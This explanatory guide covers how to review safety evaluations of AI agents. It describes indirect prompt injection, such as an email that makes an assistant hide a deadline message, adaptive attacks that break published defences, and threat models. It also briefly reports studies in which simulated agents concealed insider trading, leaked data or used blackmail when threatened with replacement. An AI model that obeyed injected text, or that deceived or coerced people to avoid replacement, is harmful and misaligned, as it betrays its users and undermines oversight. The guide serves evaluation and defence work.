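# Reviewing a safety evaluation of an AI agent system that states no limitations

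## Agent systems, attacks on them and what safety evaluations measure

An AI agent system is software in which a language model carries out tasks for someone by operating other programs, such as their mail client or code editor. A safety evaluation of such a system tests whether it does harm, either through its own errors or because somebody has tricked it. Developers run these evaluations before they release a system, and outside researchers, auditors and government institutes run others. The headline result is usually a percentage, such as attacks succeeding in 2% of attempts. That figure applies to one system, in one setup, against one set of attacks. Evaluators use a limitations statement to explain where the result may not apply. Without one, the reader has to work out the limits from the rest of the report, which takes some knowledge of how agents run and how attackers reach them.

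### One task, step by step

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and acting on what they return. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts it with a plain language model, which takes one input and produces one output. An agent keeps track of earlier steps, makes plans and changes things outside the conversation.

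Suppose a user asks an email assistant whether anything in the inbox is urgent. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the *harness* or scaffold, has to open the mailbox. The harness sends the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools (list messages, open a message, mark as read, send). The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case to list the unread messages. The harness checks that the assistant has permission, runs the command on the mail server and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and calls the tool that opens the first message. The loop continues until the model replies to the user instead of making another call. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*,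 stress that this is a loop and not a pipeline, so a fault in one round can carry over into later ones.

Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The same model may do well in a harness that asks the user before sending mail and badly in one that doesn't. An evaluation tests a *configuration*, which is the exact model version, harness version, prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and sampling settings (which control how random the model's output is). The tested configuration can differ greatly from the deployed one. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests, it said that those tests ran with reduced safeguards, unlike ordinary deployment. In one test, the testers had deliberately switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what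 the model could do without them.

### Where hostile text gets in

The weak point is the step where the harness adds a tool's result to the text. The model receives the body of an email in the same text as the user's request, and anyone can send an email. An attacker who plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email, file or web page, is attempting *indirect prompt injection*. It is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant.

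*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that included the email case. The user asks the agent for urgent mail. One message in the inbox is a fake marketing email containing the attacker's instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the agent does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary, so the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect anything. The harmful step doesn't stand out in the logs because marking mail as read is a normal part of sorting an inbox.

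Attacks can also reach an agent through channels other than email. In the same competition, attacks were hidden in product reviews, code comments, configuration files and the sidebars of web pages. Chu describes slower attacks, in which a document that an agent retrieves during a web search can corrupt its long-term memory and alter its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. Instructions can also be hidden in a tool's description or in a message from another agent.

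The harm from a successful attack depends mostly on the agent's permissions. An assistant that can only read and label mail can make its user miss a deadline, while one that can also send mail can leak the whole mailbox. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists theft of sensitive data and the running of malicious code as typical harms. CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking."

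### Four kinds of test

In some evaluations the user is the adversary. For example, the user tells an email assistant to send a fraudulent message to everyone in the address book, and the evaluators record whether it complies. AgentHarm, a widely used set of test tasks, measures this kind of direct misuse. A low score is ambiguous because the agent may have refused or may have been unable to finish the task. Evaluators can distinguish the two with a *capability control*, a matched harmless task that tests whether the agent could have done the work, such as sending a genuine newsletter to the same address book.

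Tests of indirect prompt injection assume an honest user and a hostile outsider. Six of the eight earlier agent benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues compare with their own are of this kind. Such a test needs a *threat model*, a statement of what is to be protected, who the attacker is, and what they want, know, control and can spend. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker uses the responses of the particular system or defence under test to develop an attack against it. CAISI concluded from its hijacking experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive, because a system that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones.

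Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' agent systems, collects examples from earlier research. In one, a simulated trading agent under pressure to perform concealed insider trading. In others, simulated corporate agents leaked information or resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. A milder case would be an email assistant that is told to empty the inbox by five o'clock and archives unread messages. These tests involve no attacks, so evaluators count harmful runs instead of measuring an attack success rate. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is an especially serious problem for these tests because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

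The remaining kind of test looks for failures that arise between agents. A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs can affect one another. The definition in *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows the agents to run on the same model, but excludes a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises its own work. Suppose one agent summarises incoming mail and another pays invoices based on the summaries. The first faithfully passes on a fake invoice, and the second trusts the summary. Each agent might pass a safety test by itself. *SoK* cites similar experiments, in which an attacker's content passed through honest specialist agents to a tool with special privileges. Establishing whether the interaction caused such a failure requires separate checks.

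A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other three. Coverage is also uneven. Most of the evidence in the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely came from single agents.

### Ten runs, scored

The table shows ten invented runs of the email assistant, all in the same configuration. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The attacker's email is in the inbox only in runs 1 to 5.

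| Run | Attacker's email present | Deadline email wrongly marked as read | User got a correct list of urgent mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | yes |

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of counted units (attempts, runs or tasks) in which the attack was judged to succeed. The attack succeeded in two of the five runs that contained it, so the ASR is 2/5, or 40%. *Benign utility* is how often the system completes legitimate tasks, measured apart from its safety. The user got a correct list in four of the five runs without an attack, so benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. The ASR needs to be read alongside benign utility because an assistant that refused to open any mail would have an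 ASR of zero but be useless. A report may also give *ASR@k*, the share of tasks in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The five attacked runs are five attempts at a single task, and at least one succeeded, so ASR@5 is 100% on the same data.

A *judge* filled in the last two columns. This is the person, program or model that decides whether a run counts as a success or a harm. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of things at the end. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The assistant's reply in run 2 may look good, and a judge given only that reply would miss the attack. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues mostly used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the visible reply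 revealed the attack.

If the transcript of run 3 shows that the assistant hit an error and stopped before opening any message, the attack counts as a failure only because the assistant never read it. Without that run, the ASR is 2/4, or 50%.

The choice of unit to count also changes the success rate in real data. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts. After seeing the agent's responses, they submitted 67,634 of the attempts for judging, and 8,648 of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives a success rate of about 3.2% across all models. Dividing by judged submissions would give 12.8%.

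### Who reviews these reports, and what they can see

A peer reviewer, an auditor, a regulator, a buyer and a company's safety committee may all read the same evaluation but have access to very different material. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual pattern. Internal teams can see the model's internals and its training. Third-party auditors get controlled, partial access, and regulators get at least as much. Outside researchers and ordinary users can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs.

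The usual labels for these levels are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but the meaning of grey-box varies. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts and records of tool calls but not to the internals, which is what a firm typically has when it deploys another company's model. Asking what the reviewer has access to is therefore safer than relying on the label.

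A reviewer with only the paper can redo the arithmetic and check whether the conclusion follows from the method as described, but cannot find out what happened in a particular run. A reviewer who also has the code and logs can read that run's transcript, score the runs again and check the harness's settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access, separate from any access to the model.

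With access to the live system, a reviewer can try attacks that the original evaluators didn't think of. But live access doesn't include the logs by default, and queries alone can't cover every possible input, so the findings depend on the reviewer's skill at drawing out bad behaviour. The reviewer may also be given a different version from the one released, and results may not carry over between them. For example, OpenAI gave outside laboratories early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are versions saved during development.

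Actual arrangements often fall between these levels. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it also had access to five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. By October, a METR team had employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

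Access may come with conditions on what the reviewer can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in December 2026, with access to raw model reasoning, selected internal evaluations and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce plans to report which access it asked for and which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI similarly agreed that Apollo Research, another evaluator with a pilot there, may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the deal.

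### What a limitations statement is for

A limitations statement describes where a result stops applying. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues give several reasons why a buyer shouldn't assume that one malicious email in two hundred would get through to the company's own assistant. Their attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so a real attacker, who usually knows less, might succeed less often. They also had only one turn, so a patient attacker who could follow up on the agent's response might succeed more often. The organisers asked for vendors' default protective filters to be turned off. They tested each attack once per model, although the same attack on the same model didn't always work a second time.

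Much of the paper's result holds despite these limitations. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, and success rates under shared conditions varied widely, reaching 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the buyer can't apply the 0.5% figure to an assistant that has filters and a long memory and faces repeat attackers. If the paper hadn't stated them, the figure would have been the same, and a careful reader could have worked out most of the limitations from the description of the method, though probably not that the filters were switched off.

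## Identifying the claim and what the report leaves out

A reviewer should start by writing down what the evaluators claim to have shown, because a headline rarely gives enough detail. Suppose the maker of the email assistant announces that it "resists 98% of prompt injection attacks." After reading the methods section, the reviewer can restate this claim in more detail. The evaluators tested version 3.1 of the assistant, with the vendor's filters on and permission only to read and label mail. They ran it 200 times, each time with one of 20 hostile emails in the inbox. In 4 of those runs, according to a program that checked the mailbox afterwards, the assistant marked the deadline email as read.

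The rewritten claim covers the configuration, the attacker's means, the harmful outcome, the count and the judge. If the methods section omits any of these, the reviewer leaves a blank and asks the evaluators about it. In this example, the reviewer still needs to ask at least whether the evaluators wrote the 20 emails before testing or picked them from a larger batch after seeing which ones worked.

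The rewriting also shows that the headline was about prompt injection in general, while the test was about one harmful action in one inbox. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends first defining the phenomenon, then measuring only that phenomenon.

### Five kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that an attack exists, because it requires only one well-documented run, not a success rate. The record should show the hostile email, the assistant's action and the state of the mailbox afterwards. A matching run without the hostile email helps rule out that the assistant would have marked the message as read anyway. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards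 across the malicious cybersecurity requests they had been given. That finding holds however many tries it took. But if every attack had failed, the testers could not have concluded that no successful attack exists, even after many attempts.

To assess a claim that this configuration had this success rate, the reader needs to know much more: how the evaluators chose the tasks and attacks, what they counted, which runs they excluded and how uncertain the figure is. The rate is an average over a particular set of attacks. If the evaluators added 20 weak attack emails that never worked and ran each of them ten times, the rate would fall from 4 in 200 (2%) to 4 in 400 (1%), even though the assistant hadn't changed.

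To claim that system A is safer than system B, evaluators need to test both under equivalent conditions. OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that scores would remain comparable. But a shared harness can suit one model better than another. GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the relevant parts available. An agent that loses track of a long task may also fail to finish what an attacker wants, and so look safer than it is. The comparison can also be unequal if the evaluators developed the attacks against A and only replayed them on B.

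To support a claim that a defence works, evaluators should run the same attacks with and without it, then try attacks developed against the defence itself. They should also report false positives, meaning legitimate content or actions that the defence blocks. A filter that deletes every email containing a link would stop many attacks but make the agent much less useful for legitimate tasks. OpenAI argues that a claim of robustness to expert misuse requires testing the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, because weaker tests may show only that the system resists simple prompting. In the GPT-5.5 case, the testers built a custom harness that carried their bypass from one turn to the next, which a test of single prompts would have missed. Too large a budget, however, can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

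The hardest claim to support is that a system is fit for deployment. Suppose a company receives 50 hostile emails a month that resemble the tested ones. At a 2% success rate, it should expect about one successful attack a month. That may be tolerable if the assistant only labels mail and staff can undo its mistakes, but it may not be if the assistant pays invoices. The decision to deploy depends on exposure, severity, supervision and the system's benefits, and an attack success rate measures none of these. It therefore needs what OpenAI calls an assessment, a broader judgement than an evaluation, which is a particular test. An assessment may also draw on documents and interviews.

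A single evaluation often leads to several of these claims. The results section may give a rate, the abstract may state that a defence works, and the sales page may call the product safe for business use. The reviewer should check whether the evidence supports the claim that readers will act on, which is often the one furthest from the data.

### What current guidance asks evaluators to disclose

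A reviewer who asks for missing details can cite published guidance, though none of it is a complete standard for agents. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has drafted AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to tests that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. International guidance published in July still linked to that draft. Anyone citing AI 800-2 should call it a draft unless they have found a final version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that comments were open on a different draft, about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

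The July guidance is *Best Practice*, a document for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is the network's first best-practice document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Canada's industry department, ISED, contributed a post on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, to a related series.

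The table compares these three with OpenAI's playbook. Its entries for AI 800-2 draw on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft stage by stage.

| Subject | NIST, AI 800-2 draft | ISED | International Network | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capability | Evaluations in general | Automated tests, largely of capability | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards |
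| Claim | Clear objectives and qualified claims | Purpose and context of use | Objective, exact definition and excluded aspects | Whether the test compares systems, estimates a ceiling or tests safeguards |
| System and setup | Protocol settings | Version, settings and prompts | Each change made while refining the protocol | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards and budget |
| Scoring | Item-level results; transcripts as an emerging practice | Scoring method, judge's instructions and extent of human checking | Automated scores validated against human judgements | Checks for shortcuts, refusals, contamination and deliberate underperformance |
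| Uncertainty and limits | Statistical uncertainty | Confidence intervals, caveats and limitations | Limits of the benchmark; interpretation of results out of scope | Known limitations of comparisons; whether a score is only a lower bound |

OpenAI gives the most detail on agents, and it has good reason to ask what budget was used. In an AISI test of cyberattack skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A report that omitted the budget could present the lower score as the most the model could do.

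But the coverage has large gaps. The International Network explicitly leaves out red-teaming, agentic evaluations and propensity evaluations (tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way). It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, including to AI 800-2, which mainly covers capability. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and propensity, so its advice doesn't settle what to report about an agent that causes harm without an attacker. Its main example of a safeguard test involves a malicious user, not indirect prompt injection.

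None of the four documents is written for attacks on several interacting agents. Neither ISED nor OpenAI asks evaluators to report which channel hostile text enters through, how agents pass information to one another, whether planted text survives into later sessions, or how well the system does legitimate work while a defence is running. A report could follow all the advice that applies to it and still omit these things.

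The documents also differ on conflicts of interest. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer, but OpenAI, whose models outside evaluators test, doesn't include this in its list of details to report.

In a comment on AI 800-2, Princeton University researchers say they want it to go further on agents, with repeated runs of each task and reporting on how severe failures are as well as their average frequency. They also argue that evaluators can't meaningfully check an agent's safety without transcripts. When they used a language model to check transcripts from a customer service benchmark against a list of rules, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores didn't show.

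### Conference rules on limitations

Academic conferences ask for limitations more directly. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that appears with the paper. In the 2025 version, the first question was whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflected the paper's contributions and scope, and the second was whether the authors discussed the limitations of their work. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and had to justify the answer. "Not applicable" meant that the paper had no limitations, which could be true of hardly any test of an agent. NeurIPS told authors that reviewers would not penalise honesty about limitations.

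ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main computational linguistics conferences, is stricter. Authors must include a section titled "Limitations," and a paper without one can be rejected before review. The section doesn't count towards the page limit.

These rules help a reviewer decide how to handle a gap. If a submission to an ACL conference has no limitations section, the reviewer can cite the rule it breaks. For a NeurIPS paper, the reviewer can check whether the section cited in the checklist answer covers the main claim. Neither rule applies to a company's system card, a blog post or a consultant's report to a buyer.

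Requiring a limitations section is also much easier than ensuring its quality. Authors can meet the requirement with a paragraph about testing more models in future, without mentioning that they wrote all the attacks before seeing the defence.

### How often disclosures are missing

The largest body of evidence comes from *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026). They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, chosen from 748 candidates, and used them to decide what a good report should contain. They refined the result by interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then built software that gathers published results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and community contributions, and checks each record for missing fields. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

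Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The sampling temperature was missing from 93.9%. Results on agent benchmarks should also have included an evaluation plan and "evaluation limits," but none included either. The "evaluation limits" field is one of the settings for repeating a test, so it probably refers to caps on a run, such as a maximum number of steps, rather than to a limitations statement.

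Reuel and colleagues had records from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could seldom compare scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

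Some of these figures may overstate how much information is missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or 3 of 28 fields. But the software had found a matching documentation card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark had no card. Some of the missing information may exist in a paper that the software didn't link to the result. A field missing from 100% of agent results may be one that the underlying databases don't collect.

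The study therefore measures only what a reader can find in the public record, and evaluators have written down more than that. It also covers benchmarks of all kinds, most of them unrelated to attacks. None of its headline figures counts missing limitations statements.

Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security found that none of the benchmarks it covered tested attacks that build up across sessions, such as the corruption of long-term memory, or attacks hidden in a model's weights until something triggers them. A report based on these benchmarks can't support a claim about such attacks, however fully the evaluators describe their method. Chu sorted the papers without a second person to check the categories, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

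### What a reader can infer from an omission

When omissions are this common, finding one is only weak evidence that the evaluator was careless. Suppose that half of all results come from careful evaluators and half from careless ones, and that the careless ones always leave something out. For 96.5% of all results to have an omission, the careful evaluators must leave something out 93% of the time. A reader who finds an omission should then raise the probability that the evaluator was careless from 50% to only about 52%.

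A suspicious reviewer could argue that evaluators have an incentive to publish flattering facts, so the unpublished ones are probably unflattering. That argument works when the evaluators have the information, know that readers want it and can easily publish it. It is stronger for facts that nearly everyone reports, so a security paper that gives a success rate but not the number of attempts is more worrying than one that omits the sampling temperature. It is stronger still once the reviewer has asked. If an evaluator refuses to give the number of attempts and offers no reason, that is better evidence that the number is unflattering than if the evaluator had forgotten to mention it.

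An omission limits what the report can support. The reviewer should treat an unstated condition as unknown rather than assume the worst. If the evaluators don't mention whether the vendor's filters were on, a buyer can't tell whether the 2% describes the assistant with or without them. If the filters were off, the deployed assistant may be safer than the figure suggests.

How much an omission matters depends on the claim. If the evaluators tried an attack many times and don't report how many, the claim that the attack can work still holds, provided that they documented the successful run. But the success rate has no known denominator, and a comparison with another system may be worthless. A claim that the system is fit for deployment can fail because of a single omission, such as whether the tested assistant had permission to send mail.

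A reader can't tell from a missing limitations section whether the evaluators ran further checks without reporting them, skipped them, or kept the results confidential. The reviewer usually has to ask which, and the answer affects the remedy. Adding a sentence to the report can fix an unreported check, but a skipped check requires either more testing or a narrower claim.

### Good reasons to withhold detail

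Security is the strongest reason to withhold details, because publishing working attacks on a current product gives other people the means to use them. ISED advises evaluators to withhold adversarial methods and dangerous test material, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons. It also warns about contamination, where developers train later models on published test questions and make the test useless. It therefore recommends withholding part of a dataset, probably a large part, since developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training.

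These reasons justify withholding less than evaluators sometimes suggest. They justify withholding the text of the 20 hostile emails, but rarely the number of emails, the number of runs, the model version or the assistant's permissions. ISED recommends that evaluators who can't release a dataset explain how they created and validated it, and provide summary information and perhaps synthetic examples. For the email test, evaluators could disclose that all 20 messages posed as marketing and that two people had checked that each contained an instruction, without releasing any of the messages.

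Some limitations are harder to disclose because they can help attackers. If a company writes that it never tested calendar invitations, attackers learn where to look. In the public version, the company could state that the tests covered only email, which is enough to stop a buyer from assuming wider coverage. It could give the full list of untested channels to its customers' security teams.

Commercial confidentiality can reasonably justify withholding a developer's standing instructions or the exact settings of a filter. It is a poor reason to hide that the filter was off, since that fact changes what the result means and reveals little about how the filter works. Page limits are an even weaker excuse, because authors can put settings in an appendix and ACL's limitations section doesn't count toward the page limit.

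The usual remedy is to give different readers different amounts of detail. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and from developers, who may need the full findings to fix a weakness. A journal or conference could let reviewers read the attacks in a confidential supplement. A buyer could ask for the transcripts under a non-disclosure agreement, or have an independent tester rerun a sample.

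Confidential access helps other readers only if they learn what the reviewer saw. The published report should state what the evaluators withheld, why, and who has examined it. The reviewer should say which parts they checked and whether the withheld material changed their view of the claim. For example, METR read the passages that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report, so outsiders could at least know that someone other than the developer had seen them.

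## Checking the assumed attacker and the strength of the attacks

A 2% failure rate may mean the email assistant is fairly safe if the attacker spent a month refining hostile emails on a copy of it, but the same rate is worrying if the emails came from an old public list. A reviewer has to check both the attacker the evaluators describe in their threat model and the attacks they ran, which can be much weaker than that attacker could manage.

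### What a complete threat model contains

Suppose a building firm uses the assistant and a rival wants the firm to miss a tender deadline. A complete threat model could read as follows. The asset to protect is the firm's awareness of urgent mail. The attacker wants the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. They can reach the assistant only by sending it email. They know which product the firm uses but have never seen the inbox, and they get no feedback from the firm's assistant. They can send about five emails before someone blocks the address, and they have a week and $500. Attacks through calendar invitations or by the firm's own staff are out of scope.

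Some of these eight fields interact. With $500, the rival can subscribe to the same assistant and try hundreds of draft emails on it before sending the best five to the firm. The rival then has feedback and many attempts, so a test with five emails written without feedback would understate the risk. Evaluators should count practice attempts separately from attempts on the target.

Many reports leave out several fields, but a reader can often recover them because the evaluators had to settle most of them to run the test. For example, a report might say only that "attackers tried to manipulate the agent." If the test code pastes hostile text into the body of the newest message, the entry point is email. If the judge checks whether the deadline message is marked as read, the attacker's goal is to get it marked as read. If the hostile emails are older than the assistant, their writers can't have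 had any feedback from it.

The table lists where to look for each field and what the reader would find for the large prompt injection competition from the first section.

| Field | Where to look if the report doesn't state it | The competition |
|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | What the judge treats as harm | Differs by scenario, such as the user's deadlines or the security of their code |
| Attacker's goal | The success criteria | One specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, a reply that hides it |
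| Entry point | Where the test software inserts the attack | A fixed part of one email, file, web page or similar source |
| Knowledge | What the attack writers could see | The whole earlier conversation and the exact target action, but not the full tool definitions |
| Feedback | What the writers saw after a failed attempt | The agent's response, in real time |
| Number of attempts | Run counts, and any cap in the test software | An average of 585 per participant |
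| Money or compute | Prizes, staff time, number of queries | $40,000 in prizes over three weeks |
| Out of scope | Disabled safeguards, excluded runs, plans for future work | Vendors' filters, and attacks that continue over several turns |

The average of 585 attempts per participant is an example of a recovered field. Dziemian and colleagues don't include a number of attempts in their threat model, but dividing 271,588 attempts by 464 participants gives this figure. Few participants were near that average, since a small number of them made a large share of the contributions.

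Some details, such as how many draft attacks the evaluators discarded before the test, cannot be inferred from the methods, so the reviewer has to ask about them. When the reviewer does infer a detail from the methods, the review should say so.

### How the competition's choices moved the result

The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round that doesn't count towards the published results. The rates to explain are the lowest, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

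The attackers had unusually good information, which probably raised these rates. The harmful actions were also close to the agent's current task, which may have made them harder for the model to detect. Dziemian and colleagues left it to later work to vary how close the actions were to the task.

The one-turn limit and the rule that the attack had to stay hidden from the user both lowered the rates. In attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, but its visible reply met the criteria in only about 53% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the published 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so the agent must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts to produce the 0.5% rate. A thief who needs a file only once may not care whether the user finds out afterwards. For that attacker, 2% and 16%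 are closer to the relevant rates than 0.5% and 8.5%.

It is harder to judge the effect of switching off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they act. Ten of the 13 models ran without it. The only direct comparison is for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. When the organisers replayed successful attacks from the competition on it, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. If other models behave the same way, the published rates are somewhat too high for agents that reason, but one model is weak evidence for that. The setting also complicates comparing the models at the two ends of the range, since Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 ran without it.

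### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Because their attackers knew so much, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the rates "represent an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability." A buyer could easily take this to mean that no single malicious email has more than a 0.5% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 4.5.

An upper bound on vulnerability is a rate that no attacker of this kind could beat, but the published rates are averages over everything the participants tried, including beginners' attempts and experts' rough drafts. The paper contains evidence that good attackers beat the average. The organisers collected 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded at least once and replayed them on every model. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of them worked, about five times its rate in the competition. The highest rate was 53%, for the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B. Claude Opus 4.5 again had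 the lowest rate, but it also rose fivefold, to 2.5%.

Even 2.5% understates what a well-prepared attacker could do to Claude Opus 4.5, because most of the replayed attacks had first succeeded against weaker models. The collection includes 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5. When the organisers reran attacks on the models they came from, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. Someone who has one of these 44 attacks and faces the same scenario therefore has roughly even odds or better of succeeding, rather than one chance in 200.

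More effort would also have produced more successes. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition closed. By then, participants had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If an attacker is persistent and can choose the target, these shares are more informative than the success rate per attempt.

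The rates are an "upper bound" only for attackers with the same average skill as the participants, who would probably have done worse without seeing the conversation. A more accurate limitation would be that 0.5% is the average for a crowd of mixed ability with unusually good information, that a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better, and that an attacker without it might do worse. Dziemian and colleagues come close to this elsewhere in the paper, where they warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

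### Fixed attacks, automated attacks and human attackers

A threat model may describe a determined attacker even though the test doesn't simulate one. If the evaluators assume that the rival firm can practise on its own copy of the assistant, but then test with 20 emails written last year for another product, their result shows only how the assistant handles those emails. The reviewer needs to find out where the attacks came from.

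The cheapest source of attacks is a fixed set, such as the one in AgentDojo, a widely used suite of simulated workplace tasks from ETH Zurich. The evaluator pays only for the runs, and anyone can repeat the same test on later versions of the system. But developers can train their systems on the published attacks, and attackers can use different ones.

Early tests by CAISI, the US government centre, measured how much difference it makes to write attacks for a particular model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now long out of date. The agent resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks fairly well, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks against this model, using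 a random selection of tasks from one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments. They tried the finished attacks on tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks didn't work only on the tasks used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

CAISI then made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the attacker had 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion (0.43^25), and the success rate over 25 attempts would have been practically 100%. So the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, where the attacks kept failing however often the testers tried. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another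 was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the results for such tasks separately, since an average doesn't show which of them the attacker can accomplish.

Automated adaptive attacks take more resources. A program, often with a language model inside it, proposes an attack, receives the system's response and revises the attack over many rounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied several such programs to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The programs broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

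Eight of the 12 defences were tested on AgentDojo, so those results are the most relevant to agents. Two of the eight only change the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but above 95% for both defences with their own adaptive attack. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

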